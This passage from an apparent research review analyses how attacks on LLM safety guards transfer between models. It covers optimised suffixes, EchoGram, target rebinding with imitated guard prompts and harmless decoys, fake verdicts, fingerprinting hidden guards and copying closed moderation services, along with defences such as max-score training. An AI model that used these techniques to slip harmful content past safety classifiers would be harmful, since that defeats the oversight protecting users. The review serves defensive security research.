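The paper attributes the low transfer to the guards' different image encoders. That is plausible because the attack acts directly on the encoder's output, but the paper does not test it separately, which would require two guards with the same encoder and different training. The results do suggest that shared training data is not enough for this attack to transfer. LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard come from the same project and probably share much of their data, yet transfer between them was below 4 percent.

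The alterations could survive some changes to the image. In a test on Llama Guard with fainter alterations, the success rate fell only from 78.4 to 71.2 percent after JPEG compression and to 61.4 percent after smoothing. The attack also worked on user prompts it had not been tuned on, where its success rate rose from 38 percent with one unsafe reference image to 85 percent with 100. An attack can therefore generalise well across inputs while remaining specific to one guard.

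These attacks caused false alarms, and an attack that hides an unsafe image might transfer differently. The researchers also had no reason to seek transfer, because they imagined a company that wanted to disrupt a competitor's service and would prefer images that left its own guard unaffected. An attacker who wanted transfer could tune one image against several encoders at once, so 3.7 percent is not an upper limit.

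### A common base model

Fine-tuning may preserve a base model's weaknesses if it leaves much of the model intact. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tuned jailbreak prompts on several publicly released chat models and tested the prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each model. For every base model, the prompts tuned on it worked best on its fine-tuned versions, so the result can't be due to one base model producing stronger attacks. The prompts that transferred also had a recognisable pattern in the base model's internal state, so an attacker could predict which prompts would transfer without access to the fine-tuned versions.

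*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that suffixes tuned on versions of Qwen, Llama 3 and Vicuna failed completely on fine-tuned versions of the same models. But this fine-tuning was a defence against suffix attacks, which reshaped the model so that a search for a suffix would either stall or settle on rare marker tokens that the operator could detect. Fine-tuning can therefore remove an inherited weakness, but this result gives little reason to expect that ordinary fine-tuning will.

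In the same work, training the models simply to refuse harmful requests reduced the success rate of a jailbreak method called AutoDAN from 49 to 20 percent on Vicuna and from 29 to 14 percent on Llama 3, but left it at about 61 percent on Qwen.

A guard falls between these cases. Its vendor retrains a general model to give verdicts, which is a bigger change than adapting a chatbot to a new subject, but the vendor usually isn't trying to disrupt suffix searches.

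The transfer matrix in *AnchorRep* suggests that the base model is less important. *AnchorRep* reports results for suffixes tuned on each of 19 chat models and tried on the others, with 100 harmful requests per pair. Suffixes tuned on Mistral 7B succeeded on its six relatives in the set 47 percent of the time on average, and so did suffixes tuned on Llama 2. Suffixes tuned on Qwen, which has a different tokeniser, averaged 44 percent.

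The target's own resistance mattered much more. NeuralChat, a Mistral relative, gave harmful answers to 60 to 82 percent of requests, regardless of which other model the suffixes came from. Llama 3 and Phi-2 did so for at most 1 percent. NeuralChat may have answered some of these requests even without a suffix, but the matrix has no results for that condition.

The two studies also counted success differently. Tan and colleagues counted a prompt only if it worked on both the source and the target, while *AnchorRep* counted every success on the target. *AnchorRep*'s method makes an unrelated source look better when the target is easy to attack.

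The closest evidence from guards is the false-alarm experiment by Zhang, Xiong and Mao, where strings tuned on Llama Guard 3 worked more than twice as often on Llama Guard 2 as on the original Llama Guard. Meta built versions 2 and 3 on Llama 3 generation models, which share a tokeniser, and the original on Llama 2. The difference fits both the base-model and tokeniser explanations, though leftover harmful wording may also have contributed.

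### Training data and EchoGram

Guard developers use many of the same public collections of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. If a phrase is common in the harmless data and rare in the attacks, a guard may learn to treat it as a sign of safety. Two guards trained on the same collection could then make the same mistake even if their base models had nothing in common.

Schulz and Yeung (2025), at HiddenLayer, based an attack on this idea in *EchoGram*. The attack first collects candidate sequences, which can come from the guard's own vocabulary or from public datasets, where it looks for sequences much more common in one class than in the other. It then adds each candidate to a set of prompts and counts how many verdicts change. Weak sequences can become much stronger when combined.

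Schulz and Yeung applied the vocabulary method to Qwen3Guard 0.6B and found combinations that made it mark harmful requests as safe. The same combinations worked on Qwen3Guard 4B. Schulz and Yeung suggest that a basic flaw in training may be the cause, since the larger model has better understanding but made the same mistakes.

The result makes small size a less likely explanation. But it can't isolate the effect of the training data, because Alibaba built both guards from the same family of base models, with the same tokeniser and training methods. Schulz and Yeung also give only examples of the transfer, with no success rate for either guard.

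They also claim that an attacker could reuse one successful sequence "across multiple platforms". They showed the technique working on several defences, including an older HiddenLayer classifier and a commercial one, but didn't test whether a sequence found on one vendor's guard also works on another's. The text of Schulz's later slides, *A Structural Analysis of AI Guardrail Weaknesses via EchoGram* (2026), adds no cross-vendor results. The EchoGram results are therefore evidence that the method works on several guards and that strings transfer within one vendor's series.

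A direct test would be to try sequences from a public dataset on two groups of guards, those whose developers used the dataset and those whose developers didn't, with different base models in each group. If the training-data explanation is right, whether a guard's developer used the dataset should predict the attack's success better than the guard's base model does.

Other results show that attacks don't always transfer between models with shared training data. Leong's suffixes mostly failed on a classifier with the same architecture, size and fine-tuning data as the one they were tuned on. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes tuned on either of two sizes of Llama 2 Chat failed on the other, although Meta trained both and gave them the same tokeniser. EchoGram may have transferred better between two sizes of Qwen3Guard because it tests each sequence on many prompts and keeps the sequences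 that work widely, whereas Leong fitted each suffix to a single request.

A shared tokeniser can help an attack transfer even when the attack isn't tuned to a particular guard. TokenBreak, for example, exploits the way some tokenisers split altered words. For a tuned string, a shared tokeniser at least ensures that the second guard receives the tokens the attacker chose. But tuned strings have failed to transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2, which shows that receiving the same tokens is not enough.

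### Similar internal representations

Models can also come to organise text in similar ways without a common base. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this for 20 chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 other prompts had the closest internal representations to each one. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the sets of all such neighbour pairs in models A and B, the similarity of the models is

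$$m(A,B) = \frac{|N_A \cap N_B|}{|N_A \cup N_B|}$$

If 50 of the 100 neighbours are the same in both models for every prompt, the similarity is $50/150$, or one third. The prompts are harmless, so the measure does not depend on how either model refuses dangerous requests.

The researchers then tried 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests. For each pair of models, they checked whether a jailbreak's strength on one (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

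Pairs of very similar models always had high AUROC, and so did some dissimilar pairs. High similarity was therefore a good sign of transfer but not a requirement for it. AUROC measures only how well the source ranks the attacks, so a pair can score highly even if very few jailbreaks work on the target.

Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity between models directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the source on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with some of the source's own refusals. The models in each pair became more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better, including new ones tuned on the retrained source. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the source may also have picked up other features of the target that help attacks transfer.

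*AnchorRep* used a different similarity measure and found that its rank correlation with suffix transfer was 0.91 within model families but −0.34 between them. The within-family correlation drops to 0.78 if it includes one model that was unusually resistant to suffixes from other models in its family. Between families, more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer, so a buyer could not use this measure to choose a second guard from another family.

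*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines the push of 10,000 suffixes generated for each of four chatbots. It calculates each chatbot's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. A suffix's push is how far it moves the internal state along that direction towards the harmless side.

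Push was the most consistent predictor of whether a suffix would work on a request it was not tuned for. An increase in push of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the chatbot. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained at most 5 percent of the variation. Rewarding extra push during the search for suffixes raised success on Llama 3.2 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, but too large a reward reduced it to about 1 percent.

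Those results are for new requests to the same chatbot. Push also predicted success when suffixes tuned on Llama 3.2 were used on Qwen. Too few suffixes tuned on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 to establish any pattern.

### Overfitting to the source

A search that continues after finding a working string may improve it by exploiting accidental details of the source model. *AnchorRep* offers some support for this, reporting better results for suffixes from less successful searches. But it compared only 15 suffixes, tuned on five models and all tested on Mistral 7B. A search that counts as unsuccessful on one model may count as fairly successful on another, so the two groups may differ in more than the amount of tuning.

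A second experiment in the same paper found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Suffixes from very short searches on Mistral worked on 30 percent of new requests, while those from searches fifty times as long worked on 36 percent.

*JailBound* (2026) compares two sets of prompts prepared on Qwen2.5 14B and tried on other chat models. One set came from the most aggressive results of the search, and the other from results where the model's safety behaviour was especially sensitive to change. The aggressive set transferred less well to every target. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it succeeded 34.1 percent of the time, and the other set 48.3 percent. The researchers suggest that the aggressive prompts may have overfitted to Qwen.

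Model family made no clear difference in those tests either. Averaged over both sets, the success rate was 50.2 percent on Llama 3.2 1B and 49.8 percent on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The researchers caution that their results do not establish a causal role for family similarity.

Overfitting is easier to see in *AnchorRep*'s results. Suffixes tuned on Qwen worked on Qwen 54 percent of the time, while suffixes tuned on any other model worked on it at most 12 percent of the time. Much of the tuning evidently helped only against the model it was done on. An attacker can reduce overfitting by tuning on several models at once, as PRP did.

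### How far this applies to guards

A language-model guard calculates the gap between its two verdict logits as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final internal state. Its verdict therefore depends on the state's position along a single direction, from safe to unsafe, much as a chatbot's refusal depends partly on the refusal direction. The idea of push applies easily to guards too, but a particular string may not affect a guard as it affects a chatbot, because the two learn different tasks even when they start from the same model.

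In a rough check, Du and colleagues used five attacks to tune text on three chatbots, then placed existing guards in front of the chatbots. The attacks succeeded 53 percent of the time with no guard, 26 percent with Llama Guard, and less than 1 percent with WildGuard or GuardReasoner. Text tuned to make a chatbot comply therefore rarely got past two of the three guards. The comparison doesn't include the same requests without an attack, so Llama Guard may have missed some of them regardless of the tuning.

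The findings about chatbots are most useful for predicting transfer between guards that share a base model. Such guards should be treated as likely to share weaknesses until someone tests them. The evidence supports no simple rule for guards with different base models. Heavily tuned strings often fail to transfer between them, but a guard with narrow margins may still let through text that nobody tuned for it.

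Testing Bassani and Sanchez's existing suffixes on other guards would also show how much a shared base model contributes to transfer, because NVIDIA's Llama Guard Defensive has the same base as Meta's original Llama Guard. Recording the change in score as well as the verdict would show whether a suffix failed because it barely moved the score or because the score started far from the threshold.

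## Inserted text that makes a guard judge the wrong thing

An optimised suffix pushes a guard towards the wrong verdict on a harmful request. Other attacks use ordinary language, either telling the guard which verdict to give or supplying something harmless for it to judge instead. These attacks don't require access to the guard's weights, though knowing how its prompt is arranged helps.

### Policy and content in one stream of text

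A language-model guard receives its policy and the text under review in one input, so only wording and labels distinguish them. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Mistral's guard, which places the operator's instruction, a yes/no question and the text under review in three labelled fields of a single message. The labels are plain text, so a user can type the same labels into a request.

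OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard separates the policy from the content more firmly by putting the policy in a system message and the content in a user message. OpenAI trained the model to follow the system message when they conflict. The separation is imperfect, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). One test used user messages designed to make the model say a forbidden phrase. The 20B guard scored 0.512, where higher is better, while its general-purpose base model scored 0.639. The 120B guard also did worse than its base model (0.728 against 0.780). OpenAI had no explanation for the decline. The test treated the models as chatbots, so it is only weak evidence of how well they resist interference when classifying content.

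Labels that identify the source of a text may fail because models pay more attention to its style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that language models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even when its label indicates someone else. The models' internal representations of inserted text closely resembled those of text from the trusted source it imitated. Forged reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, succeeded 60 percent of the time against leading models that almost never failed without it. Before the model had written anything, the degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would work. These experiments covered chatbots and agents, but many guards are built from the same kinds of model.

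### Persuading a guard to say "safe"

In persuasion, the attacker inserts text to ask or argue for a "safe" verdict, for example a command to ignore the policy, a claim that someone has approved the content, or a fake record of an earlier check. In target rebinding, the attacker imitates the guard's own prompt so that the guard grades a harmless passage, called a decoy, instead of the harmful request.

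A researcher can test whether a guard was persuaded or is grading the decoy by replacing the harmless decoy with a harmful one. A persuaded guard would still clear the text, while a guard that is grading the decoy would flag it.

Plain persuasion rarely works on harmful requests. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent the same texts to Jev, two of OpenAI's GPT models and three GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Commands and justifications got at most 6 percent of flagged requests past any of them, and a command to ignore the safety question worked on none. Even the 6 percent may be noise, because it occurred on the GPT models, which changed 5.5 to 7.5 percent of their decisions when given the same unaltered text again.

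Phishing emails got through more easily than harmful requests, perhaps because no single feature of an email settles the verdict. With two fake moderation results inserted, 29 percent of the emails that Jev had flagged got past it, whereas neither fake result had got any harmful requests past it. The rate for emails was 33 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 28 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 to 11 percent for the GLM models. On Jev, a fake record containing a false verdict on the email often worked, but one that only claimed an administrator's approval almost never did.

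The largest effect was on Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard, which missed 62 percent of the phishing emails it had previously flagged once a sentence described the email as a training example. The same sentence had no effect on Jev, and it raised the share of prompt injections flagged by Meta's other guard, Prompt Guard 2, from 66 to 100 percent. The two Meta guards were doing different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a sentence that helps an attacker with one guard can backfire on another from the same vendor. Detecting phishing is also an unusual task for Llama Guard 3, which caught only 52 percent of the emails before the attack.

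Sometimes it is unclear what a guard should judge. Li and colleagues added a sentence to each harmful request, asking only for a general explanation, for teaching purposes, of why someone might do such a thing. This got 54 to 56 percent of flagged requests past the GPT models, 15 to 28 percent past the GLM models and 9 percent past Jev. The researchers suggest that Jev scored the harmful request inside the message, while the other models scored the mild answer that the message asked for. Clearing the message may be correct if a chatbot would give only the mild answer, but the experiment did not include a chatbot's answers.

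### A fake verdict against OpenAI's detector

A fake record can also change the confidence a guard reports. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) attacked a jailbreak detector that OpenAI had released four days earlier in its Guardrails toolkit. The detector gets a verdict and a confidence score from a general-purpose model, by default GPT-4.1 mini, and blocks the prompt if the score is at least 0.7. It blocked the researchers' original jailbreak with a score of 0.95.

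They then added a fake verdict that misstated the threshold. The model still classed the prompt as a jailbreak but reported a confidence just below the real threshold of 0.7, so the detector let it through and the protected model wrote harmful instructions. When the researchers lowered the real threshold to 0.6, the detector blocked the same prompt. A similar addition to a web page got past another of the toolkit's detectors, which is meant to stop AI agents from acting on planted instructions. The agent then tried to send a secret value to an outside address.

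McCauley and Schulz conclude that if a model is vulnerable to prompt injection, a judge built on the same type of model will be too. Their demonstration doesn't show that one weakness defeated both, because the successful prompt combined a jailbreak for the protected model with a separate addition for the judge. They tested only one judge model and give no success rates. The fake verdict was also tailored to this detector, whose prompt is public. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, four general kinds of fake verdict worked only 6 to 19 percent of the time on Shieldstral.

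### Target rebinding on Shieldstral

The independent researcher Utkarsh Kanwat wrote that paper mainly to measure target rebinding. This attack leaves the harmful request unedited and adds an imitation of the guard's question and a harmless decoy. Shieldstral then receives two questions, each with a passage to judge, and nothing in the format shows which pair came from the operator. Kanwat proposed that the guard answers the question in the last complete pair.

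The main test used 75 harmful requests that Shieldstral had flagged with scores above 0.9. The table shows how many it cleared after different text was inserted.

| Text added after the request | Requests cleared |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| An instruction to disregard the text above | 0% |
| Filler of similar length | 0% |
| Imitation instruction and question, without a decoy | 0% |
| Decoy only, with an imitation label | 9% |
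| Imitation question and decoy | 100% |
| Imitation instruction, question and decoy | 92% |

Adding an instruction to the full attack made it slightly less effective, which suggests that the guard wasn't obeying instructions in the text. The question and decoy together lowered the median score from 0.986 to 0.016. The gap between the "yes" and "no" logits went from about 4.3 to about −4.1, so the typical request passed by a wide margin. Even with a threshold of 0.1, the guard cleared 84 percent of requests.

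Changing the decoy gives stronger evidence. In a follow-up with 39 requests, Shieldstral cleared all of them with a harmless decoy, 33 percent with a borderline one, and none with a decoy that it flagged when shown alone. Kanwat had planned this comparison for the main test, but the decoy intended as harmful scored only 0.03 alone, so it became the borderline case.

With that borderline decoy in place, the guard's median score was 0.71, far above the score for the decoy alone, so the original request still had some influence. In a larger test with 40 decoys, those that scored below 0.1 on their own succeeded 98 percent of the time, and those that scored above 0.9 never did. The borderline decoy also scored below 0.1 on its own but worked only a third of the time, so a decoy's own score predicts success well but not perfectly.

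An attacker doesn't need to know the operator's exact question. A generic safety question worked 89 percent of the time and a series of five wrong guesses worked every time, but a single question on an unrelated subject worked only 9 percent of the time. Mistral varied the wording of questions during training so that operators could phrase their policies freely, which may also make the guard more likely to accept an attacker's wording.

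The 100 percent result is the highest of several attack success rates measured on this guard. On 300 requests from six public sources, with a lower flagging threshold and a variety of decoys, the same form of attack succeeded 70.9 percent of the time. The explanation rests only on the guard's behaviour. Kanwat tried to trace the effect by copying parts of the model's internal state from one input to another, but this did not reveal which passage the guard was grading.

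### The same idea on guards from five vendors

A benchmark in the same paper applies 52 families of attack to five guards. The families differ in features such as labelling style, language, position and number of imitations. Of the 600 harmful requests (200 for OpenAI's guard), the table counts only those that each guard flagged without an attack.

| Guard | Requests flagged | Best family | Copy of the guard's own format | Instructions only | Imitation with a harmful decoy |
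|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B (Mistral) | 300 | 99.2% | 71.7% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 374 | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 168 | 100% | 73.6% | 20.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (Alibaba) | 536 | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 113 | 100% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Kanwat identified the best family for each guard after seeing the results, which favours the attack. Text that copies the guard's own format is a fairer measure because its design was fixed before the test, and it still succeeded at least 71.7 percent of the time. Four of the guards are small, and three of those have larger versions that might behave differently. ShieldGemma's figures cover only the minority of harmful requests that it caught before the text was inserted.

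Imitating a guard's prompt therefore transferred to every vendor, but the same wording often did not. On Llama Guard 3, a generic imitation with one question and one harmless decoy worked 84 to 100 percent of the time in every labelling style and language tested. Generic forms worked at most 18.3 percent of the time on Qwen3Guard and 2 to 13 percent on gpt-oss-safeguard.

The number of successful families shows the same divide. Of the 52 families, 44 got more than half of the flagged requests past Llama Guard 3 and 36 got more than half past Shieldstral, so at least 28 reached that level on both. Only 8 reached it on Qwen3Guard, and the totals don't show whether any of those 8 also reached it on Llama Guard 3. Some families copy each guard's own format, so a family that works on two guards may use different text for each.

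Kanwat suggests that each guard grades the most recent complete task in its input, and that the guard's format determines what counts as complete. A question and a passage are enough for Shieldstral, but Qwen3Guard seems to need much more. In a small test of Qwen3Guard on 40 requests, imitating only the conversation under review worked on 5, while imitating the whole task, including the policy and its list of categories, worked on all 40. Filler as long as the full imitation worked less than 5 percent of the time on the main test set, so length does not explain why the full imitation worked.

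The prompt format may be part of the cause. The prompts for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both instruct the model to assess only the last user message. If the submitted text contains something that looks like a later message, a guard that judges only that part is arguably following its instructions.

A generic text that gets past Llama Guard 3 would thus usually fail on Qwen3Guard. But the formats of downloadable guards are public, so an attacker who knows which guard is in use can adapt the imitation to it with little effort. The benchmark does not show how often one text could get past two guards with different formats. Kanwat released scores for individual items, which could help answer this where two guards received the same text.

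OpenAI's separation of system and user messages did not stop the attack. The 71.7 percent in the table came from imitations without any instruction. In an earlier check on 30 flagged requests, a similar attack worked 93 percent of the time with a harmless decoy and never with a harmful one, the same pattern as on Shieldstral. Llama Guard 4, also in that check, cleared all 29 requests it had originally flagged, but the attack may have broken the hosting provider's message format, so that result may not be rebinding.

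With gpt-oss-safeguard, an attack's success can also depend on how the operator reads the output. When a text contained several imitations, the guard sometimes returned a separate verdict for each passage. Two of the attack families succeeded about 3 percent of the time if any "unsafe" verdict counts as a flag, but 87 to 91 percent of the time if only the last verdict counts.

Rebinding is a poor explanation for ShieldGemma's failures. One kind of imitation worked 84.3 percent of the time with a harmful decoy and 83.3 percent with a harmless one, so the guard's verdict hardly depended on whether the decoy was harmful. The added text seems to have disrupted its judgment more generally. On Llama Guard 3, harmless text with no imitation worked 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent on Shieldstral. Imitating the prompt raised Llama Guard 3's rate by up to 59 points, but part of its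 weakness comes from sensitivity to whatever text comes last.

### Training a guard to judge all of the text

Simple precautions barely helped Shieldstral. Adding a policy line to ignore instructions in the content made no difference, as expected if the attack contains no instruction. Altering the labels inside the content or fencing the content off still left attack success rates of 88 to 93 percent. Special tokens that users cannot type also did not help when the guard had not been trained on their meaning.

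A filter for text resembling labels reduced the attack success rate from 75.0 to 23.2 percent. All the attacks that got past it used labels in languages missing from its list. The filter also flagged more than half of a set of harmless structured texts, such as forms and chat logs.

Kanwat had more success by training Shieldstral to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. Let $q$ be the original guard's score for a whole text and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ its scores for the separate parts. The target score during training is the largest of these:

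$$t = \max(q,\ q_1,\ \dots,\ q_k)$$

Suppose a harmful request scores 0.98 alone, a decoy scores 0.01 alone, and the two together score 0.02. The training target for the combined text is then 0.98, which trains the guard not to lower the score when the decoy is added.

A guard that learns to disregard imitation prompts might also disregard whatever follows them, and an attacker could then put harmful text there. Training with the maximum prevents this. A guard whose training target came only from the original text flagged 0.8 percent of harmless texts followed by an imitation prompt and a harmful passage. The guard trained with the maximum flagged all of them, as the original guard had.

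This method reduced attack success from 75.0 percent to 0.8 percent in one training run and 1.6 percent in the other. The test used attack families, questions and decoys that were absent from training. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed almost the same, so the guard still missed more than half of the harmful texts in the test sample.

Every attack in that test placed the imitation after the request. An adaptive search with access to the guard's scores and up to 300 attempts per request still succeeded on 47 of 50 requests. In 34 of those 47 cases, the best attack put the imitation before the request, an order used in fewer than 2 percent of the attacked training examples. Combining the training with special tokens around the content reduced the search's successes to 34 of 50. This was the only test in which the tokens clearly helped.

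Much of the remaining weakness is unrelated to imitation. A similar search that added only harmless user prompts succeeded on 26 of the 47 requests. In a separate test, GCG's optimised suffixes also worked on all 20 requests.

The same training reduced attack success on Llama Guard 3 from 82.0 to 2.5 percent, but it added more false alarms than it did on Shieldstral. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.4 percent of harmless texts that contained a harmless imitation before the training and 22.5 percent after it. On Shieldstral, the rate rose only from 0.2 to 0.7 percent. The added false alarms could matter to an operator whose users paste in prompts or forms for legitimate reasons.

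On Qwen3Guard, false alarms on such texts rose from 10.5 to 25.9 percent. Attack success fell from 9.5 percent to zero. This is weak evidence for the defence, because most of the attacks were generic forms that seldom worked on Qwen3Guard even without it. Kanwat could not explain why false alarms rose so much more on these two guards. All five vendors received a report of the attack in October 2026, and none had replied when the paper was written.

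### Guards that answer the request

A guard can also answer a prompt instead of judging it. Young found two guards that did this, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6 percent of its responses and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1 percent. The answers included disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people. Young suggests that the guards reverted to the behavior of the general-purpose assistants they were built from. Inan and colleagues had warned in 2023 that Llama Guard might write unsafe text if someone prompted it as a chatbot.

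The rates are approximate because an automated check counted long conversational replies and Young confirmed only a sample by hand. They also don't show whether the same prompts triggered this behaviour in both guards. Young considers the behaviour worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful text, though that text reaches a user only if the operator's software passes it on.

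A more likely danger is that the software looks for the word "unsafe", fails to find it and lets the request through. Shieldstral avoids this because it never writes an answer, and its software compares only the scores for "yes" and "no". With a guard that does write text, an operator can block any request that gets no readable verdict, although this will also block some harmless requests.

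## Reaching closed moderation services through open or copied guards

Vendors of hosted moderation services keep their guards' prompt formats and weights private, so an attacker can't copy the prompt exactly or calculate how a change to a text would affect its score. The attacker can still use trial and error, but the vendor receives every attempt.

Keeping a moderation service closed doesn't help against attacks that need no tuning. For example, text hidden in an emoji got past Microsoft's hosted detector as easily as the open ones. For attacks that need tuning, the attacker can check whether the closed product contains an open guard, tune text on an open guard and hope it also gets past the closed one, or train a copy of the service. An attacker with an account can also query the service directly.

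### Identifying a hidden guard

*Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AP-Test, a method for finding out which guard a product uses. It adds an optimised prefix to each of 50 simple, harmless questions, so that one candidate guard wrongly flags the question while a general safety classifier still rates it safe. The tester then sends these prompts to the product. A chatbot is unlikely to refuse them on its own, so frequent refusals suggest that the candidate guard is present.

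Let $r_t$ be the share of the prompts that the candidate flags when tested alone, and $r$ the share that the product refuses. The match score is

$$M = \left(\frac{\min(r,\ r_t)}{r_t}\right)^2$$

A score above 0.5 counts as a match, so the product's refusal rate has to be more than about 71 percent of the candidate guard's.

The guards that AP-Test tried to recognise were WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues built test systems from two chatbots, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, each with one of ten guards or none. AP-Test gave the right answer for every system, whether the guard checked requests or replies. It was also right for all 36 systems that used different guards on input and output. However, the researchers built all of these systems themselves and left out proprietary guards. The results show that an attacker can recognise an open guard inside a closed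 product and then attack it with full access to its weights, but not that anyone can recognise a hosted service in the same way.

AP-Test also provides rare evidence of tuned text transferring between vendors. NVIDIA made its defensive and permissive guards by further training Meta's original Llama Guard. Prompts tuned on Meta's guard had match scores of 1.00 on the defensive version and 0.81 on the permissive one. The second score means that the permissive guard raised the false alarm about 90 percent as often as Meta's did. This supports the idea that guards with a common base share weaknesses, at least for false alarms.

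The low scores between unrelated guards are less informative, because the optimisation was designed to avoid prompts that other guards would flag. When Yang and colleagues removed that constraint, prompts tuned on Llama Guard 3 also triggered WildGuard 86 percent of the time. Some of those prompts may simply have become alarming enough for any guard to flag.

### Training a copy of the service

An attacker can also train a copy on the service's verdicts and tune text against that copy, much as Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow did with images in 2016. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes copies that match the original only on ordinary inputs from copies that also match it on adversarial inputs. An attacker needs the second kind, which is harder to make.

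Searching for texts that fool a copy tends to find the places where the copy is wrong, even if the copy usually agrees with the service. Suppose the service flags 98 of 100 harmful texts, and the copy flags 94 of those 98 and neither of the other two. The copy and the service agree on 96 percent of the texts. But the attacker uses only the six texts that the copy cleared, and the service flags four of those.

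In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to copy the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They trained an open 8B Llama model to answer jailbreaks and prompt injections, using scores from the commercial system as rewards. They then based new training prompts on those where the copy and the original differed most. The queries cost less than $85.

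The paper's main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, but this rate comes from multiple-choice questions about ethical values and is weak evidence of which texts the copy would block. The table shows two measures that are more relevant. The harm scores are Llama Guard's ratings of each system's answers to jailbreak prompts, where lower is safer.

| System copied | Copy's accuracy in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones | Harm score, original | Harm score, copy |
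|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90% | 0.025 | 0.201 |
| DeepSeek | 84–89% | 0.114 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3 | 85–89% | 0.054 | 0.294 |

The copies were still far from the originals by the second measure. The copy of ChatGPT had eight times ChatGPT's harm score. The copies also imitate whole systems rather than just guards, because Yao and colleagues could not separate a guard's refusals from the chatbot's.

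Their "transferability" test measured transfer between attack types, not between vendors. They trained a copy on jailbreaks and tested it on prompt injections, then did the reverse. In both cases the copies separated harmful from harmless prompts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96. In the main experiments, they didn't try evasions found on a copy against the commercial system, so it remains unclear whether such a copy would help an attacker.

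Huang, Xiu and colleagues (2025), in *DualBreach*, made simpler copies of OpenAI's and Google's text moderation services, using as few as 1,100 queries for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's. They compared how many of 300 harmful requests each service and its copies cleared. OpenAI's service cleared 279, and its copies cleared 276 to 294. A close match was easy to achieve here, because a copy that cleared everything would have agreed with the service on 93 percent of the requests. Google's service was harder to imitate. It cleared 123 requests, while its copies cleared 165 to 204.

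### Text prepared on Llama Guard 3

Huang and colleagues also tested transfer without copying the target guard, using Llama Guard 3 as the surrogate. They had a language model invent an innocent-looking prompt that might lead to a given harmful answer. They then tuned the prompt's wording using gradients from Llama Guard 3 and an open chatbot, and tried the result once on each of four other guards. Two of these, from NVIDIA and Guardrails AI, are toolkits that combine several detectors. The table shows total results for three sets of 100 requests.

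| Requests cleared, out of 300 | Llama Guard 3 | NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Guardrails AI | OpenAI (hosted) | Google (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 61 | 137 | 103 | 279 | 123 |
| Rewritten | 286 | 296 | 273 | 300 | 106 |
| Rewritten and tuned | 284 | 297 | 277 | 300 | 129 |

OpenAI's service cleared every attacked request, but it had already cleared 93 percent of the requests in their original wording, so the attack changed the verdict on only 21. Many of the original requests may fall outside the service's categories, since a request for help with a crime is not necessarily hateful or violent.

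The full attack barely worked on Google's service. Llama Guard 3 cleared 284 of the finished prompts and Google's service cleared 129, so between 113 and 129 got past both. That is a transfer rate of 40 to 45 percent, but Google's service had cleared 41 percent of the unmodified requests.

Tuning added almost nothing even on Llama Guard 3, where rewriting alone got 286 requests through. The experiment is therefore mostly a test of rewriting, which worked on four of the five guards without being fitted to any of them. Tuning made a visible difference only on Google's service, where it raised the number of requests cleared from 106 to 129. That increase is borderline evidence that tuning helped. Rewriting had lowered the number cleared on that service, and tuning did little more than reverse the drop.

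Letting some of the rewritten prompts through may also be correct. In the paper's example, a request for an assassination weapon becomes a question about preventing assassinations while respecting civil liberties. With Llama Guard 3 in front of it, GPT-4 gave answers that counted as harmful to 182 of the 300 finished prompts. The scoring also made it easy for an answer to count as harmful. An answer without a refusal phrase automatically received 0.5 and needed only 0.4 out of 1 for harmfulness to reach the threshold of 0.7.

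The results also depend on the guards' thresholds. Google's service returns scores for 16 categories without a fixed cut-off, and Huang and colleagues chose 0.5. With a lower cut-off, the service would have flagged more. It's also unclear how far the OpenAI results apply to OpenAI's current service. OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, but *DualBreach*, published in April 2025, describes a service with 11 categories, the number OpenAI's service had in 2023.

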